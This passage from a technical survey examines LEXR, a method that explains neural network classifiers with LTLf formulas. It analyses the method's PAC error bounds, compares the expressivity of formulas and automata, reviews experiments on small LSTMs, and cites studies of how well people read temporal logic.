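The binomial distribution gives a sharper bound, which is the error rate at which three or fewer failures among 74 words would have a probability of exactly 5%. This rate is about 0.10, half of Mayr's figure. The observed failure rate is 4%. Mayr's bound is looser because its derivation replaces the probability of the failures themselves by 1. At an error rate of 10%, three particular words all fail with a probability of only one in a thousand.

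Mayr's bound on the error becomes useless with many failures. It exceeds 1 once 26 of 74 words fail, while the exact calculation still limits the error to about 0.45. Keeping ε at 0.05 and calculating the confidence instead works even less well. For three failures in 74 words, the formula gives about 1,860 for the probability of a mistake. Ghosh and Neider saw values above 1 in their experiments and decided to judge unfinished explanations by their accuracy on a separate set of words.

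Mayr tried the bound on a badly trained network, which disagreed with its intended DFA on 43% of test words, to describe what the network had learned. All 20 runs stopped because the automaton reached its size limit, and they produced six different DFAs with 11 to 13 states. Each DFA's measured disagreement with the network was below both the bound and 0.05. An unfinished run can therefore produce a good approximation even though it failed a strict test.

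Both bounds assume that the formula was fixed before the verifier drew the words. This is true of the last proposal tested, because each test uses new words. When the run stops can still distort the result. Some counterexamples make the learner's next search much longer, so a test's outcome can influence whether it is the last one. A user might also pick the formula with the fewest failures across all rounds. Using δ/2^i in round *i* covers both cases, since the bounds then hold for all rounds at once. With three failures among the 144 words of round 6, the error bound is 0.053 by the plain binomial calculation and 0.090 with this correction.

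If time runs out before the verifier has tested the learner's latest formula, neither bound applies to that formula. The user can avoid these problems more easily by fixing the formula they want to keep and testing it on newly drawn words. If 40 of 1,000 such words refute it, its error is below about 5.2% with 95% confidence.

### Allowing a few failures

The same reasoning justifies a test that allows a few failures, so that the loop discards fewer short formulas that are nearly right. A formula that is wrong on 1% of words has only a 55% chance of passing a test of 60 words that allows no failures. A test of 153 words that allows up to three failures gives the same assurance about bad formulas, and this formula passes it 93% of the time.

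Mayr considered such a rule and derived the sample sizes from the looser bound, which requires 384 words instead of 153. The thesis keeps the strict test, arguing that the larger sizes take a lot of computation to find and that tolerating failures would not guarantee that the loop ends. The first objection is weak, because a short program finds the exact sizes immediately. The second is correct for networks that no formula approximates, but for other networks the loop would often end sooner and with a shorter formula.

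### Efficient learning is a stronger requirement

A class of formulas is "efficiently PAC learnable" if some algorithm can find a good approximation of every formula in the class, under every distribution, in time polynomial in the size of the formula, 1/ε and 1/δ. LEXR guarantees only that any formula it returns is probably good. The guarantee does not limit the number of rounds or the time the learner spends on each.

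Ghosh and Neider bound the number of words needed for *m* rounds. This number grows roughly as m²/ε, so 100 rounds at ε = δ = 0.05 would take about 76,000 words. Running the network that many times is manageable, but *m* itself has no useful bound.

The learner needs few examples, so their number is not the main obstacle. Suppose that a formula of size eight or less describes the network exactly. By Roy's estimate, there are roughly 7^8, or 5.8 million, formulas of that size. Each formula with an error of 5% or more agrees with the network on *r* random words with probability at most e^(−0.05r), so about 370 words are enough to be 95% certain that no such formula fits them all. The learner could skip the loop, take 370 labelled words at the start and return any formula of size eight or less that fits them.

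The hard part is finding that formula. The search is NP-hard in several closely related settings, and a SAT encoding of 370 words would be much larger than one of a few counterexamples. The loop therefore uses more random words than a single sample would, 1,366 in ten rounds, but the solver handles only the few that exposed a mistake. This saves time in practice but does not change the worst case.

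For DFAs, by contrast, Angluin's algorithm takes polynomial time with the help of membership queries. This assumes that some DFA accepts exactly the same words as the network, but Mayr notes that a recurrent network may have no such DFA.

### Single words and worst cases

The formula is either right or wrong about a given word, so an ε of 0.05 does not mean it has a 95% chance of being right about that word. Its errors may all fall on the words that matter most to the user. If the network accepts 10% of the test words, a formula with an error just below 5% could wrongly reject almost half of those. For a single word, running the network is easier and safer.

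A network might accept exactly the words that contain an *a* but not the string *abcabcab*. Among the 59,049 words of ten symbols, 27 contain this string. The formula F a is wrong only on those 27, so its error is 0.046%. It passes a test of 74 words 97% of the time, and LEXR's certificate would be correct.

The verifier would need to draw about 6,550 words for a 95% chance of finding at least one exception, although someone who already knows the forbidden string could write one directly. Each additional symbol in the string would at least roughly triple the number of words needed.

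## Choosing the description language: formulas or automata

LEXR's loop is guaranteed to terminate only if some LTLf formula describes exactly what the network does in the region. A two-state automaton can describe some simple behaviours that no LTLf formula can. Whether an exact formula exists depends on which languages LTLf can define and which languages the type of network can recognize.

### What LTLf can define

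LTLf defines the same languages as first-order logic over words, whose formulas use variables for positions, compare positions with <, and test which symbol a position holds. For example, F(a ∧ X(G b)) becomes "there is a position *x* that holds *a*, some position comes after *x*, and every position after *x* holds *b*". *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) credits this equivalence to a theorem by Kamp and also describes the class as the star-free languages, which are built from single symbols with union, concatenation and complement, without the star operator for unlimited repetition.

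Some repetitive patterns are still star-free. Over the alphabet *a*, *b*, the formula a ∧ G(a ↔ X b) defines exactly the words *ab*, *abab*, *ababab* and so on. It requires the word to begin with *a*, and a position to hold *a* exactly when the next one holds *b*. But LTLf cannot express modular counting. For example, a two-state DFA that switches states at every *a* can recognize the words with an even number of *a*s, but no LTLf formula defines this language. Since every LTLf formula has an equivalent DFA, DFAs are strictly more expressive.

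To see why no formula works, consider words made only of *a*s. If a formula nests at most *d* X operators inside one another, it gives the same verdict on all such words with more than *d* symbols:

1. A symbol has the same truth value at every position, and combining values with "not" and "or" does not change this.
2. X copies a value from one position to the right. Each nested X therefore lets the value differ at one more position near the end of the word.
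3. U adds no further positions. To the left of the last *d* positions, φ and ψ no longer change. If ψ is true there, so is φ U ψ, and if both are false, φ U ψ is false. If only φ is true, φ U ψ has the same value as one position to the right.

The verdict for "an even number of *a*s" changes with every added *a*, so no single formula can follow it.

DFAs can't recognize balanced parentheses either. A DFA with *k* states must reach the same state after two different numbers of opening parentheses between 0 and *k*. If we then add the closing parentheses that balance one of these strings, the DFA must accept both or reject both, although only one is balanced. But a formula can describe balanced parentheses up to any fixed nesting depth. At depth one, the language is the same as *ab*, *abab* and so on, with parentheses in place of the letters.

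### What the loop does without an exact formula

If a network accepts exactly the words with an even number of *a*s, LEXR's formulas have to keep growing. The words made up of *m* and *m* + 1 *a*s have different labels, so once both are counterexamples, any formula that fits them must nest at least *m* X operators and have a size of at least *m* + 1.

The loop can still end if an approximation passes the test. Let O₁ be the formula *a*, and for *k* > 1 let O*ₖ* state that exactly one of *a* and X O*ₖ₋₁* is true. O*ₖ* is true of a word with up to *k* symbols exactly when the word has an odd number of *a*s. Each increase of *k* by one adds four subformulas. On longer random words over *a* and *b*, O*ₖ* is wrong half the time, because it ignores everything after the first *k* symbols.

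If the test words average five symbols and their lengths vary as in the sampler of Khmelnitsky and colleagues, the first of these formulas with an error below 5% is the negation of O₁₂, which has size 47. If the words average ten symbols, it is the negation of O₂₄, which has size 95. Smaller acceptable formulas may exist, but Roy reports that exact learners stall at around size ten, which suggests that LEXR would reach its time limit before finding one.

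Balanced parentheses are easier to approximate, because few random words are balanced. Of the 1,024 words of ten parentheses, 42 are. The errors of formulas that recognize nesting only up to some depth are:

| Depth recognized | Balanced words wrongly rejected | Error |
|---|---|---|
| none (⊥) | 42 | 4.1% |
| 1 | 41 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 26 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1% |

All of these formulas are acceptable at ε = 0.05, though a test of 74 words would still refute ⊥ about 95% of the time. A user who receives a formula for depth two may conclude that the network fails on deeper nesting, when in fact the verifier drew too few deeply nested words.

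Automata have the same weakness. Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a network on words with one kind of parenthesis and a neutral symbol until it classified all 50,000 validation words correctly. They then extracted DFAs from it five times at each of several settings. Every DFA passed its test, even at ε = 0.00005 with more than 200,000 random words, although no DFA recognizes the language they trained the network on.

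### Which languages networks can recognize

Recurrent networks can represent any regular language exactly, as Weiss and colleagues note, so a network may learn a language that no LTLf formula can describe. Weiss and colleagues trained seven small recurrent networks on the Tomita grammars, a standard set of seven simple languages over 0 and 1. Their method recovered every language from the networks, each in under a second. Three of the languages have no LTLf formula because membership depends on whether some count is even or divisible by three. One of these requires even numbers of both symbols.

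State space models are a newer kind of recurrent network. They compute each state from the previous one with a linear rule,

h(t) = G · h(t − 1) + c,

where the matrix G and the vector c can depend on the current input. Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, compare several types with a version of LTLf whose operators look back instead of ahead. One of these is S ("since"): at a given position, a S b means that a *b* has occurred and every symbol after it has been an *a*.

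In a diagonal model, each number in the state evolves separately from the others. One number can track whether *a* S *b* holds: the input *b* sets it to 1, *a* leaves it unchanged, and any other input resets it to 0. Using such constructions, Alsmann and colleagues prove that diagonal models with fixed precision can recognize every language definable in LTLf.

They also prove that these models cannot recognize the set of words consisting of an even number of *a*s. While the model reads only *a*s, each number in the first layer's state follows the same rule at every step, such as h ← 0.5 · h + 1. Diagonal models use no negative factors, so the number can only rise or only fall. Because it can take only finitely many values, it eventually stops changing, and the same argument then applies to the next layer. The model therefore classifies all sufficiently long words of *a*s the same way, as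 an LTLf formula does.

A time-invariant model uses the same matrix G for every input, but G can mix the numbers in the state. If G swaps two numbers at every step, starting from (1, 0), the state shows whether the position is odd or even, so the model can recognize the language that the diagonal one cannot. Alsmann and colleagues conjecture that time-invariant models cannot recognize a S b over three symbols. They have not proved this, partly because rounding makes these models hard to analyse.

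For transformers, the result depends on how the model represents positions. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers with fixed precision that attend only to earlier positions. Without any position information, these transformers recognize exactly the languages definable by formulas whose only temporal operator is P ("at some earlier position"). The model classifies a word after its last symbol, so the formula P(a ∧ ¬P ⊤) expresses "the word begins with *a*", because only the first position has nothing before it. No such formula expresses "the word ends with *a*".

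| Language | LTLf formula | Transformer without position information | Diagonal state space model |
|---|---|---|---|
| words that begin with *a* | yes | yes | yes |
| words that end with *a* | yes | no | yes |
| *ab*, *abab*, *ababab* and so on | yes | no | yes |
| words of *a*s only, of even length | no | no | no |

Most current language models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate the vectors that attention compares by an angle that grows with the position. Jerad and colleagues show that if the angles repeat after a fixed number of positions, the transformer can also test a position's remainder for any fixed divisor, such as whether the position is odd or even. It can then recognize the last language in the table. For conventional RoPE, whose angles never repeat, they prove only that a model can look back a fixed number of steps, and only over a limited range of lengths.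 In their training experiments, no model with conventional RoPE generalized to longer words on either of the last two languages in the table.

These results use operators that look back, whereas LEXR's formulas look ahead. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) cites a 1980 result that both kinds of logic define the same languages. A transformer of the kind without position information therefore always has an exact LTLf formula, and LEXR's loop must end on it, though this may take impractically long. The same holds for fixed-precision diagonal state space models under some further restrictions. Alsmann and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that the only regular languages these models recognize are star-free.

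The region can also make an exact formula possible. If it contains finitely many words, such as all words of up to ten symbols, some formula lists the accepted ones. If a network has learned balanced parentheses, the formula ⊥ is exact for words that begin with a closing parenthesis, because the network rejects all of them.

A network trained on a language that LTL defines may not learn that language. Pert, Alrajeh and Russo's *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages* (2025) trained simple recurrent networks on 27 languages from LTL formulas, using sequences of 2 to 64 symbols. It encoded each infinite word as a finite beginning, a separator and a block that repeats forever. On sequences of up to 512 symbols, 25 networks were right at least 98% of the time. The other two were perfect on shorter sequences but fell to chance level after about 300 and 345 symbols. A verifier that draws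 words of ten or twenty symbols would certify the original formula for these two networks and miss their failure on longer sequences.

### Richer logics

A more expressive logic can remove some of these limits. *Learning Interpretable Models in the Property Specification Language* (Roy, Fisman and Neider, 2020) extends Neider and Gavran's SAT encoding to the Property Specification Language (PSL), an industrial standard that adds regular expressions to LTL. With the new operator ↦, the formula ρ ↦ φ is true if φ holds at the last position of every prefix of the word that matches the regular expression ρ.

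On finite words over *a* and *b*, PSL can define "an even number of *a*s" as

(u u)* u b* ↦ X ⊤, where u stands for b* a.

The expression on the left matches every prefix that has an odd number of *a*s, and the right side requires the word to continue after each such prefix. The whole word therefore cannot have an odd number of *a*s. The formula has size eleven, counting distinct subformulas and subexpressions. The same construction works for any regular language, because its complement also has a regular expression.

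PSL formulas can also be shorter than LTL formulas that fit the same sample. Roy and colleagues construct a sample for each number *n*, consisting of one accepted and one rejected word. A single small PSL formula fits all of these samples, while any LTL formula that fits the *n*-th sample has size greater than 2*n*. They report that their learner takes about as long as the one for LTL. PSL still cannot express balanced parentheses, and its readers must understand regular expressions as well as temporal operators.

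Signal temporal logic is a variant for inputs that are real numbers over time, such as a car's speed. It replaces symbols with comparisons and attaches time intervals to the operators, so G[0,5] (speed > 30) means the speed stays above 30 for the next five seconds. Roy and colleagues cite work from 2017 on learning such formulas from data. LEXR's termination proof does not cover this logic, whose numerical thresholds raise the same problem as those of pacX.

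### Building an automaton with L*

The other option is to learn a DFA. Angluin's L* algorithm keeps a table in which each row stands for the beginning of a word and each column for an ending. Each entry records whether the network accepts the beginning followed by the ending. L* assigns two beginnings to the same state if their rows are identical.

Suppose a network over *a* and *b* accepts the words with an even number of *a*s. L* starts with the empty word as its only ending and queries the empty word, *a* and *b*. The network accepts the empty word and *b*. The row for *a* is new, so *a* becomes a second state, and L* queries *aa* and *ab*, whose rows match existing ones. After five membership queries, L* has the correct DFA for a language that no LTLf formula defines.

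Mayr works through a case that also needs a counterexample, in which the network accepts the empty word, *ab*, *abab* and so on. L* first puts *a* and *b* into the same state, because the network rejects both, and the resulting DFA wrongly accepts *bb*. When L* receives *bb* as a counterexample, it compares *ab*, which the network accepts, with *bb*, which it rejects. It therefore adds the ending *b* as a column, which separates the two states:

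| Beginning | Ending: none | Ending: *b* |
|---|---|---|
| none | accept | reject |
| *a* | reject | accept |
| *b* | reject | reject |

These three rows are the states of the correct DFA. L* chooses most of its words itself to tell states apart, whereas LEXR's learner receives only words the verifier has used to refute a formula.

### Finding counterexamples for a DFA

Mayr and Yovine run L* without looking inside the network, and answer its equivalence queries with the random test that LEXR later adopted. In the example, the two-state DFA accepts about a third of all long random words over *a* and *b*, while the network accepts almost none of them, so a first test of 74 words will almost certainly return a counterexample. L* may never finish if the network's language is not regular, so Mayr and Yovine also limit the number of states and the length of the queries.

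The method of Weiss and colleagues does look inside. It divides the network's state space into cells, starting with a single cell for everything. It then runs the network and the proposed DFA in parallel on the same words and records which DFA state goes with each cell. Two kinds of conflict can arise:

- The network and the DFA give different verdicts on the word read so far. This word is a counterexample.
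- Two words lead the network into the same cell but the DFA into different states. Some ending separates these two DFA states, so the method appends it to both words and runs them through the network. If the DFA is wrong about either, L* receives a counterexample. Otherwise, the cell is too coarse, and a classifier splits it.

In the example, there is only one cell at first, so it contains the network's states after the empty word and after *a*. These correspond to different DFA states, and the network accepts the empty word and rejects *a*, as the DFA does, so the method splits the cell. If the network's state after *b* then falls into the same cell as its state after *a*, the method explores no further from it, so it never tries *bb* and accepts the wrong DFA.

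This problem also occurred in their experiments. Without safeguards, the method mostly accepted DFAs with about two states, which were often right on only 55% to 75% of words. Weiss and colleagues therefore make the first split much finer, along up to ten dimensions of the state space. They also check one known accepted and one known rejected word, or a hundred random ones, before accepting a DFA.

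The advantage shows on networks trained to recognize balanced parentheses with any of 26 letters allowed between them. Random words rarely contain nested parentheses. For one network, random search found two counterexamples in 400 seconds, and the second took 33 seconds. The method of Weiss and colleagues found ten, each usually nested one level deeper than the last, and none took more than eleven seconds. One of the ten was an unbalanced word that the network accepts, although the network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training words correctly.

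L* tries to learn the network's language exactly, including its errors, so the DFA can become very large. For the email network that accepts 25.net, L* proposed a DFA with 134 states after about three minutes, and this DFA classified the training words almost at random. LEXR's learner also makes no allowance for errors, but it may still find a short formula when the list of counterexamples is short.

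Whether a formula or an automaton is shorter depends on the language. For the words over *a* and *b* whose tenth symbol from the end is *a*, the smallest DFA has 1,024 states because it must track the last ten symbols. A formula takes 15 distinct subformulas to state that an *a* occurs somewhere and that the last position is nine steps later. For "an even number of *a*s", the smallest DFA has two states, while a formula needs at least twelve subformulas even if it only has to be correct on words of up to twelve symbols.

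### Checking a stated property

Users often only want to know whether a network respects a rule, which does not require a description of the network's whole language. Mayr and colleagues use L* to learn the set of words that the network accepts but the rule forbids. They answer each membership query by running the network on the word and checking whether the word breaks the rule. The rule can be any program that classifies words, including another network. LEXR targets the same set if the user chooses the negation of the rule as the region, but it returns a formula instead of a DFA.

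The alternative is to extract a DFA for the whole network and then check the DFA, which can raise false alarms. Mayr and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches on a network trained on runs of a car's cruise control. The rule being checked allowed a brake action only after an acceleration. The direct procedure found no violation and took less than a second each time. Five of the extracted DFAs violated the rule, but the network rejected all the offending words the model checker produced. Testing two million more random words for each of these DFAs also found no real violation.

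They also used the procedure to check whether two networks accept the same words. Both networks had passed tests against the same specification, but they differed on the empty word. LTLf as defined here cannot express this difference, because evaluating a formula requires a first position.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues run their model checker before the DFA is finished, on every DFA that L* proposes. If the network accepts a forbidden word that the model checker finds, the search is over, and otherwise the word goes back to L* as a counterexample. Only when the model checker finds nothing does a random test compare the DFA with the network. On 138 pairs of a network and a specification, with a limit of ten minutes each, the results were:

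| Method | Average time (s) | Pairs with a violation found | Average length of the word found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing only | 92 | 122 | 111 |
| Extracting a DFA, then checking it | 444 | 30 | 7 |
| Checking every proposed DFA | 21 | 109 | 11 |

Random testing found the most violations, but the words it found were ten times as long as the combined method's, so they gave less insight into the cause. The DFAs can also lead from one error to a family of similar ones. For example, one network wrongly accepts *abcee*, and *abce* forms a loop in the DFA. When Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the loop up to 100 times, the network wrongly accepted every resulting word. They found such families for 81 of the 109 violations.

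### Networks with an exact answer

A SAT solver can replace random testing in the equivalence query when the network is binarized, meaning that its weights and activations take only two values. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2018) shows how to translate such a network into a propositional formula that computes the same function. For example, a neuron that fires when at least two of its three inputs *x*, *y* and *z* are on becomes (x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ z) ∨ (y ∧ z).

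*Verifying Binarized Neural Networks by Angluin-Style Learning* (Shih, Darwiche and Choi, 2019) uses this in a learning method modelled on Angluin's. The learner proposes an ordered binary decision diagram, which tests the input bits in a fixed order. The solver looks for an input in the chosen region on which the diagram and the network differ. If the learner proposes *x* ∧ *y* for the neuron above, the solver can return the input in which *x* and *z* are on and *y* is off. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the diagram matches the network on every input in the region, and no ε or δ is needed. The finished diagram also makes it easy to count the inputs that violate a property and to find what they have in common.

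These networks read a fixed number of bits, not words of any length. To apply the method to a binarized recurrent network, one could write out its computation for words of up to, say, twenty symbols and give the result to the solver. The answer would be exact for those words but would not cover longer ones.

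## Experiments: accuracy, size and human understanding

Ghosh and Neider tested LEXR in 2020 on six small LSTMs with roughly two thousand weights each. Three learned the languages of the short formulas F a, F(a ∧ X b) and G(a → X b) over the alphabet *a*, *b*, *c*. The other three learned email addresses, balanced parentheses and the alternating bit protocol, which sends messages over an unreliable line and numbers both messages and acknowledgements 0 and 1 in turn. All six classified more than 99.9% of their test words correctly.

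Ghosh and Neider wrote between 7 and 19 regions for each network, 66 in total. They ran LEXR 250 times on each region, with ε = δ = 0.05 and a limit of 400 seconds. Their baseline was Mayr and Yovine's method, which learns a DFA with L* and random tests. They adapted it to handle regions, and both methods used the same verifier. Accuracy is the share of words in a separate test set that the formula or DFA classifies correctly, which for words outside the region means rejecting them.

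### Wins and losses on the short languages

The first two networks gave these average results on eight of their regions:

| Network trained on | Region | Formula size | Accuracy | Time (s) | DFA states | DFA accuracy | DFA time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F a | ⊤ | 2.0 | 100% | 3.1 | 2.0 | 100% | 0.3 |
| F a | ⊥ | 1.0 | 100% | 0.9 | 80.9 | 44.7% | limit |
| F a | F b | 5.0 | 100% | 13.5 | 27.3 | 98.5% | 218 |
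| F a | F ¬b | 2.0 | 100% | 3.1 | 2.0 | 100% | 0.3 |
| F(a ∧ X b) | ⊤ | 5.0 | 100% | 16.0 | 3.0 | 100% | 0.4 |
| F(a ∧ X b) | ⊥ | 1.0 | 100% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.3 |
| F(a ∧ X b) | F c | 6.9 | 56.9% | limit | 43.7 | 99.0% | 382 |
| F(a ∧ X b) | G a | 1.0 | 100% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.3 |

LEXR found an exact formula for all eleven regions of the first network and for six of the seven regions of the second. It failed on the region F c. The correct formula there, (F c) ∧ F(a ∧ X b), has size eight, and the learner did not find it within 400 seconds. A typical last proposal was (F(X b)) ∧ (a U ¬(X b)), which does not contain *c*. Its accuracy of 57% is close to worthless, because one of the constant formulas ⊤ and ⊥ is right on at least half of any set of words. Ghosh and Neider expect that the learner would find the correct formula with more time.

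Some numbers in the DFA columns are surprisingly large. The baseline built 27 states where four are enough to check that a word contains both *a* and *b*, 44 where six are enough for *ab* and *c*, and 81 where one is enough to reject every word. L* normally finds such small automata quickly. In this table, the baseline did well only when the region left the network's language unchanged, as ⊤ and F ¬b do, or when the right answer was ⊥ and the network rejected the first few words that L* queries, so that its first proposal was already correct.

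That pattern would arise if the adapted learner labelled words by the network's classification alone while the verifier also took the region into account, because the learner would then receive contradictory answers and keep adding states. This is a conjecture from the numbers, since Ghosh and Neider say only that they modified the method to handle regions. If it is right, the adaptation made the automata large, and their size is weak evidence against DFAs as explanations. Where both methods succeeded, the DFA had no more states than the formula had subformulas, though states and subformulas are hard to compare.

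### Parentheses, email addresses and a protocol

The alphabet for the parentheses network is *l* (left parenthesis), *r* (right parenthesis) and *a* (anything else). LEXR was exact on nine of twelve regions. It timed out on the other three, where its accuracy averaged 54%. The DFAs averaged at least 44 states for every region and were more accurate than LEXR only on the three where it timed out.

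The nine successes are less impressive than they sound, because the formula was ⊥ for six of them and described words without any parentheses for the other three. LEXR failed on the only three regions that contain a balanced word with parentheses. It therefore never succeeded where the formula had to describe matching, which is consistent with the fact that no LTLf formula defines balanced parentheses.

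Two of the nine regions contain no words at all. One is ⊥, which Ghosh and Neider included on purpose. The other is

F l ∧ F r ∧ ¬F((l ∨ a) U r).

The formula (l ∨ a) U r is true at any position where *r* holds, because "until" does not require anything to come first. So F((l ∨ a) U r) means the same as F r, and the region is empty because *r* would have to both occur and not occur. The answer ⊥ is therefore correct there for any network.

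On the 19 email regions, the DFAs were more accurate wherever the network had learned something other than the intended pattern, but they had more than 100 states on average. On the protocol, the two methods were about equally accurate on five of the ten regions and the DFAs were more accurate on the other five, but they were larger on eight of the ten. LEXR took longer on most regions of both problems.

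### Faults behind near-perfect test scores

The network trained on G(a → X b) made no errors on its 1,200 or so test words, but the 34-symbol word that it wrongly accepts refuted the intended rule. LEXR went on to certify a different formula for the region ⊤:

G((X(c U b)) U (b ∨ c)).

Since each position holds exactly one symbol, this is equivalent to G(a → X(c U b)). After every *a* there may be some *c*s, and then a *b* must follow. For the region F a, LEXR certified

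(G(a → (a U b))) U (a ∧ G(a → (a U b))),

which is equivalent to (F a) ∧ G(a → (a U b)). Under this formula, several *a*s may stand in a row if a *b* follows them. The two explanations contradict each other:

| Word | Intended rule | Explanation for ⊤ | Explanation for F a |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ab* | accept | accept | accept |
| *acb* | reject | accept | reject |
| *aab* | reject | reject | accept |

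All three words contain an *a*, so both explanations cover them, and at least one explanation must be wrong about the network on each of *acb* and *aab*. Both certificates may still be valid, because each certificate allows its formula to be wrong on up to 5% of the test words.

Ghosh and Neider attribute both unexpected formulas to the network's imperfect learning. For F a, a simpler possible explanation is that the solver found the unexpected formula first, since the intended rule restricted to this region, (F a) ∧ G(a → X b), also has size seven. The two formulas disagree on only 3.6% of uniformly random words of twenty symbols, which a test at ε = 0.05 can easily miss.

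The explanation for ⊤ accepts another 3.6% of such words that the rule rejects. If the network's test words were of this kind, about 44 of the 1,200 broke the rule in the way the certified formula allows, and the network rejected all of them. In that case, the size-five rule that the loop discarded described the network better than the certified formula of size seven. Anyone can reproduce the fault on the 34-symbol word by running the network, but neither formula is good evidence about what kind of fault it is.

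### A formula about the sixth symbol

The email network shows the same problem more plainly. Its alphabet has four symbols, for a letter, a digit, the @ sign and the dot. For the region of words that begin with a digit, some of which the network wrongly accepts, LEXR returned X(X(X(X(X ∘)))), in which ∘ stands for the dot. Five X operators lead from the first symbol to the sixth, so the formula means that the sixth symbol is a dot. (Ghosh and Neider's text gives the fifth position.)

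The network is very unlikely to use such a rule. The formula does not mention digits, and it accepts a word that begins with @ if the sixth symbol is a dot, although LEXR's definition requires the formula to reject every word outside the region. If the test words are uniformly random, a quarter of those with six or more symbols satisfy the formula, but the network accepts hardly any of these. A formula with an error that large would almost never pass the verifier's test. The formula must therefore be the last proposal of an unfinished run, and ⊥ would have been far more accurate.

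With only a few counterexamples, the learner can produce a formula like this by chance. Suppose the list contains two words labelled 1 and two labelled 0, all random and at least ten symbols long. A particular formula of the form "the *k*-th symbol is *s*" fits all four with probability (1/4)² · (3/4)², or 3.5%. With ten positions and four symbols there are 40 such formulas, so on average 1.4 of them fit by chance. With three words of each label the average is still 0.26, and the learner can also try formulas of many other forms. When a new counterexample rules out one formula that fit by chance, the learner moves on to another.

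For words with two @ signs, and for words with no dot after an @, LEXR again returned formulas that only require a letter at some fixed position. Ghosh and Neider conclude that the network has not learned the pattern for addresses and that LEXR shows promise for verification. The counterexamples alone support the conclusion about the network. A user should look at them first, and be suspicious of a formula that refers to a fixed position unless that position has a meaning in the application.

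### Size as a stand-in for interpretability

Ghosh and Neider did not test their formulas on readers. They compared sizes, and on that measure LEXR usually won. Their own results include small formulas that are hard to read. For the parentheses network and the region ⊤, the last proposal had size eight:

((F l) U (¬(F l))) ∧ (¬((¬(F l)) U r)).

The English version of the formula follows the operators one by one and is about as hard to understand as the formula itself. But the formula's meaning is simple. Its first half is true exactly when the last symbol is not a left parenthesis. Its second half is true when the first symbol is not a right parenthesis and the word contains a right parenthesis only if it also contains a left one. These are sensible necessary conditions for balance, but they also admit unbalanced words such as *arlr*. A reader has to work out the meaning by cases, and the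 formula's size does not indicate how much work that takes.

Equivalent formulas of the same size can also differ in how easy they are to read. G((X(c U b)) U (b ∨ c)) and G(a → X(c U b)) both have size seven, and most readers would surely prefer the second, but the solver's size criterion ranks them equally.

For the protocol network and words without the acknowledgement *ack1*, LEXR returned ¬(msg0 ∨ (msg1 ∨ (ack0 ∨ ack1))). Ghosh and Neider read this as ⊥, since every position holds one of the four symbols. But ⊥ has size one and this formula has size eight, so a learner that returns a smallest formula would have returned ⊥ unless the formula had to accept some counterexample. The formula is false on every non-empty word, so the counterexample was almost certainly the empty word, which the prototype seems to treat as a position without a symbol.

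Papers in this field often assume that logic is readable. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mention temporal logic together with words such as "interpretable". Of the 25 that claimed formulas were interpretable for people, three cited social science research, and none had asked anyone but the authors to interpret a formula. The assumption persisted in the line of work that produced LEXR. In *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2023) again bounded the size of the learned models to make them "concise and, thus, interpretable".

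### How well people read temporal logic

A LEXR user must write the region as a formula, read the formula that explains the network, and judge from it whether the network behaves as it should. Researchers have measured how well people do all three tasks, but never with formulas that describe a neural network.

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested people on LTL over infinite sequences in four rounds. The first round collected typical mistakes from 90 students. The later rounds involved 57 students on a logic course, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. These three groups got 23%, 15% and 24% of the answers wrong when describing a formula in English, and 47%, 28% and 47% wrong when writing a formula for an English sentence.

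A second study is closer to LEXR because it covers LTLf. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, tested two classes of students who had attended lectures on the logic, and participants in a research symposium on it. They also tested beginners, on ordinary LTL, once after reading a textbook chapter and again after a lecture. These are the shares of wrong answers:

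| Group | People | Does this word satisfy the formula? | Describe the formula | Write a formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2023 | 22 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Students, 2024 | 18 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Symposium participants | 24 | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Beginners, after reading | 31 | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| Beginners, after a lecture | 24 | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, and the symposium participants were short of time, so small differences between rows mean little. The differences between columns are clearer. Trained people can usually tell whether a given word satisfies a formula, but they misdescribe about one formula in six, and beginners misdescribe nearly half. These were short formulas about three coloured lights, comparable in size to LEXR's. Writing formulas is the hardest task for every group, and LEXR users have to write formulas for their regions.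 The empty parentheses region suggests that even experts in the logic can make mistakes.

Several of the recorded misreadings would affect LEXR's output directly:

- Half of the 57 students in the 2022 study, and nine of the 11 who spoke aloud, took x U y to allow that *y* never happens. They would wrongly think that *aaa* satisfies a U b.
- Some beginners read X(X(X x)) as a statement about every position on the way. Such a reader would take the email formula to require a whole row of dots.
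- Some readers add a G that is not there, and turn a condition on the first position into a rule for the whole word.
- Four people in the finite-word study thought that ¬X(blue) requires a next position. It is in fact true at the end of a word.

Another misreading, that x U y requires *x* to become false when *y* becomes true, does less harm. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues ask about this in the talk *Eventually, Understanding* (2026). In LEXR's words, only one symbol can hold at a position, so in a U b, *a* must stop when *b* arrives. The mistake therefore matters only when the operands are longer formulas.

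Judging whether a formula guarantees the right behaviour is harder than describing it. Siu and colleagues gave 62 people formulas in signal temporal logic, the variant for numerical signals. Each formula restricted a team's movements in a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. Each participant saw 30 formulas and had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, some such plans would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. They were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

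Participants were more often right than wrong about formulas that guaranteed a win, but more often wrong about formulas that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers.

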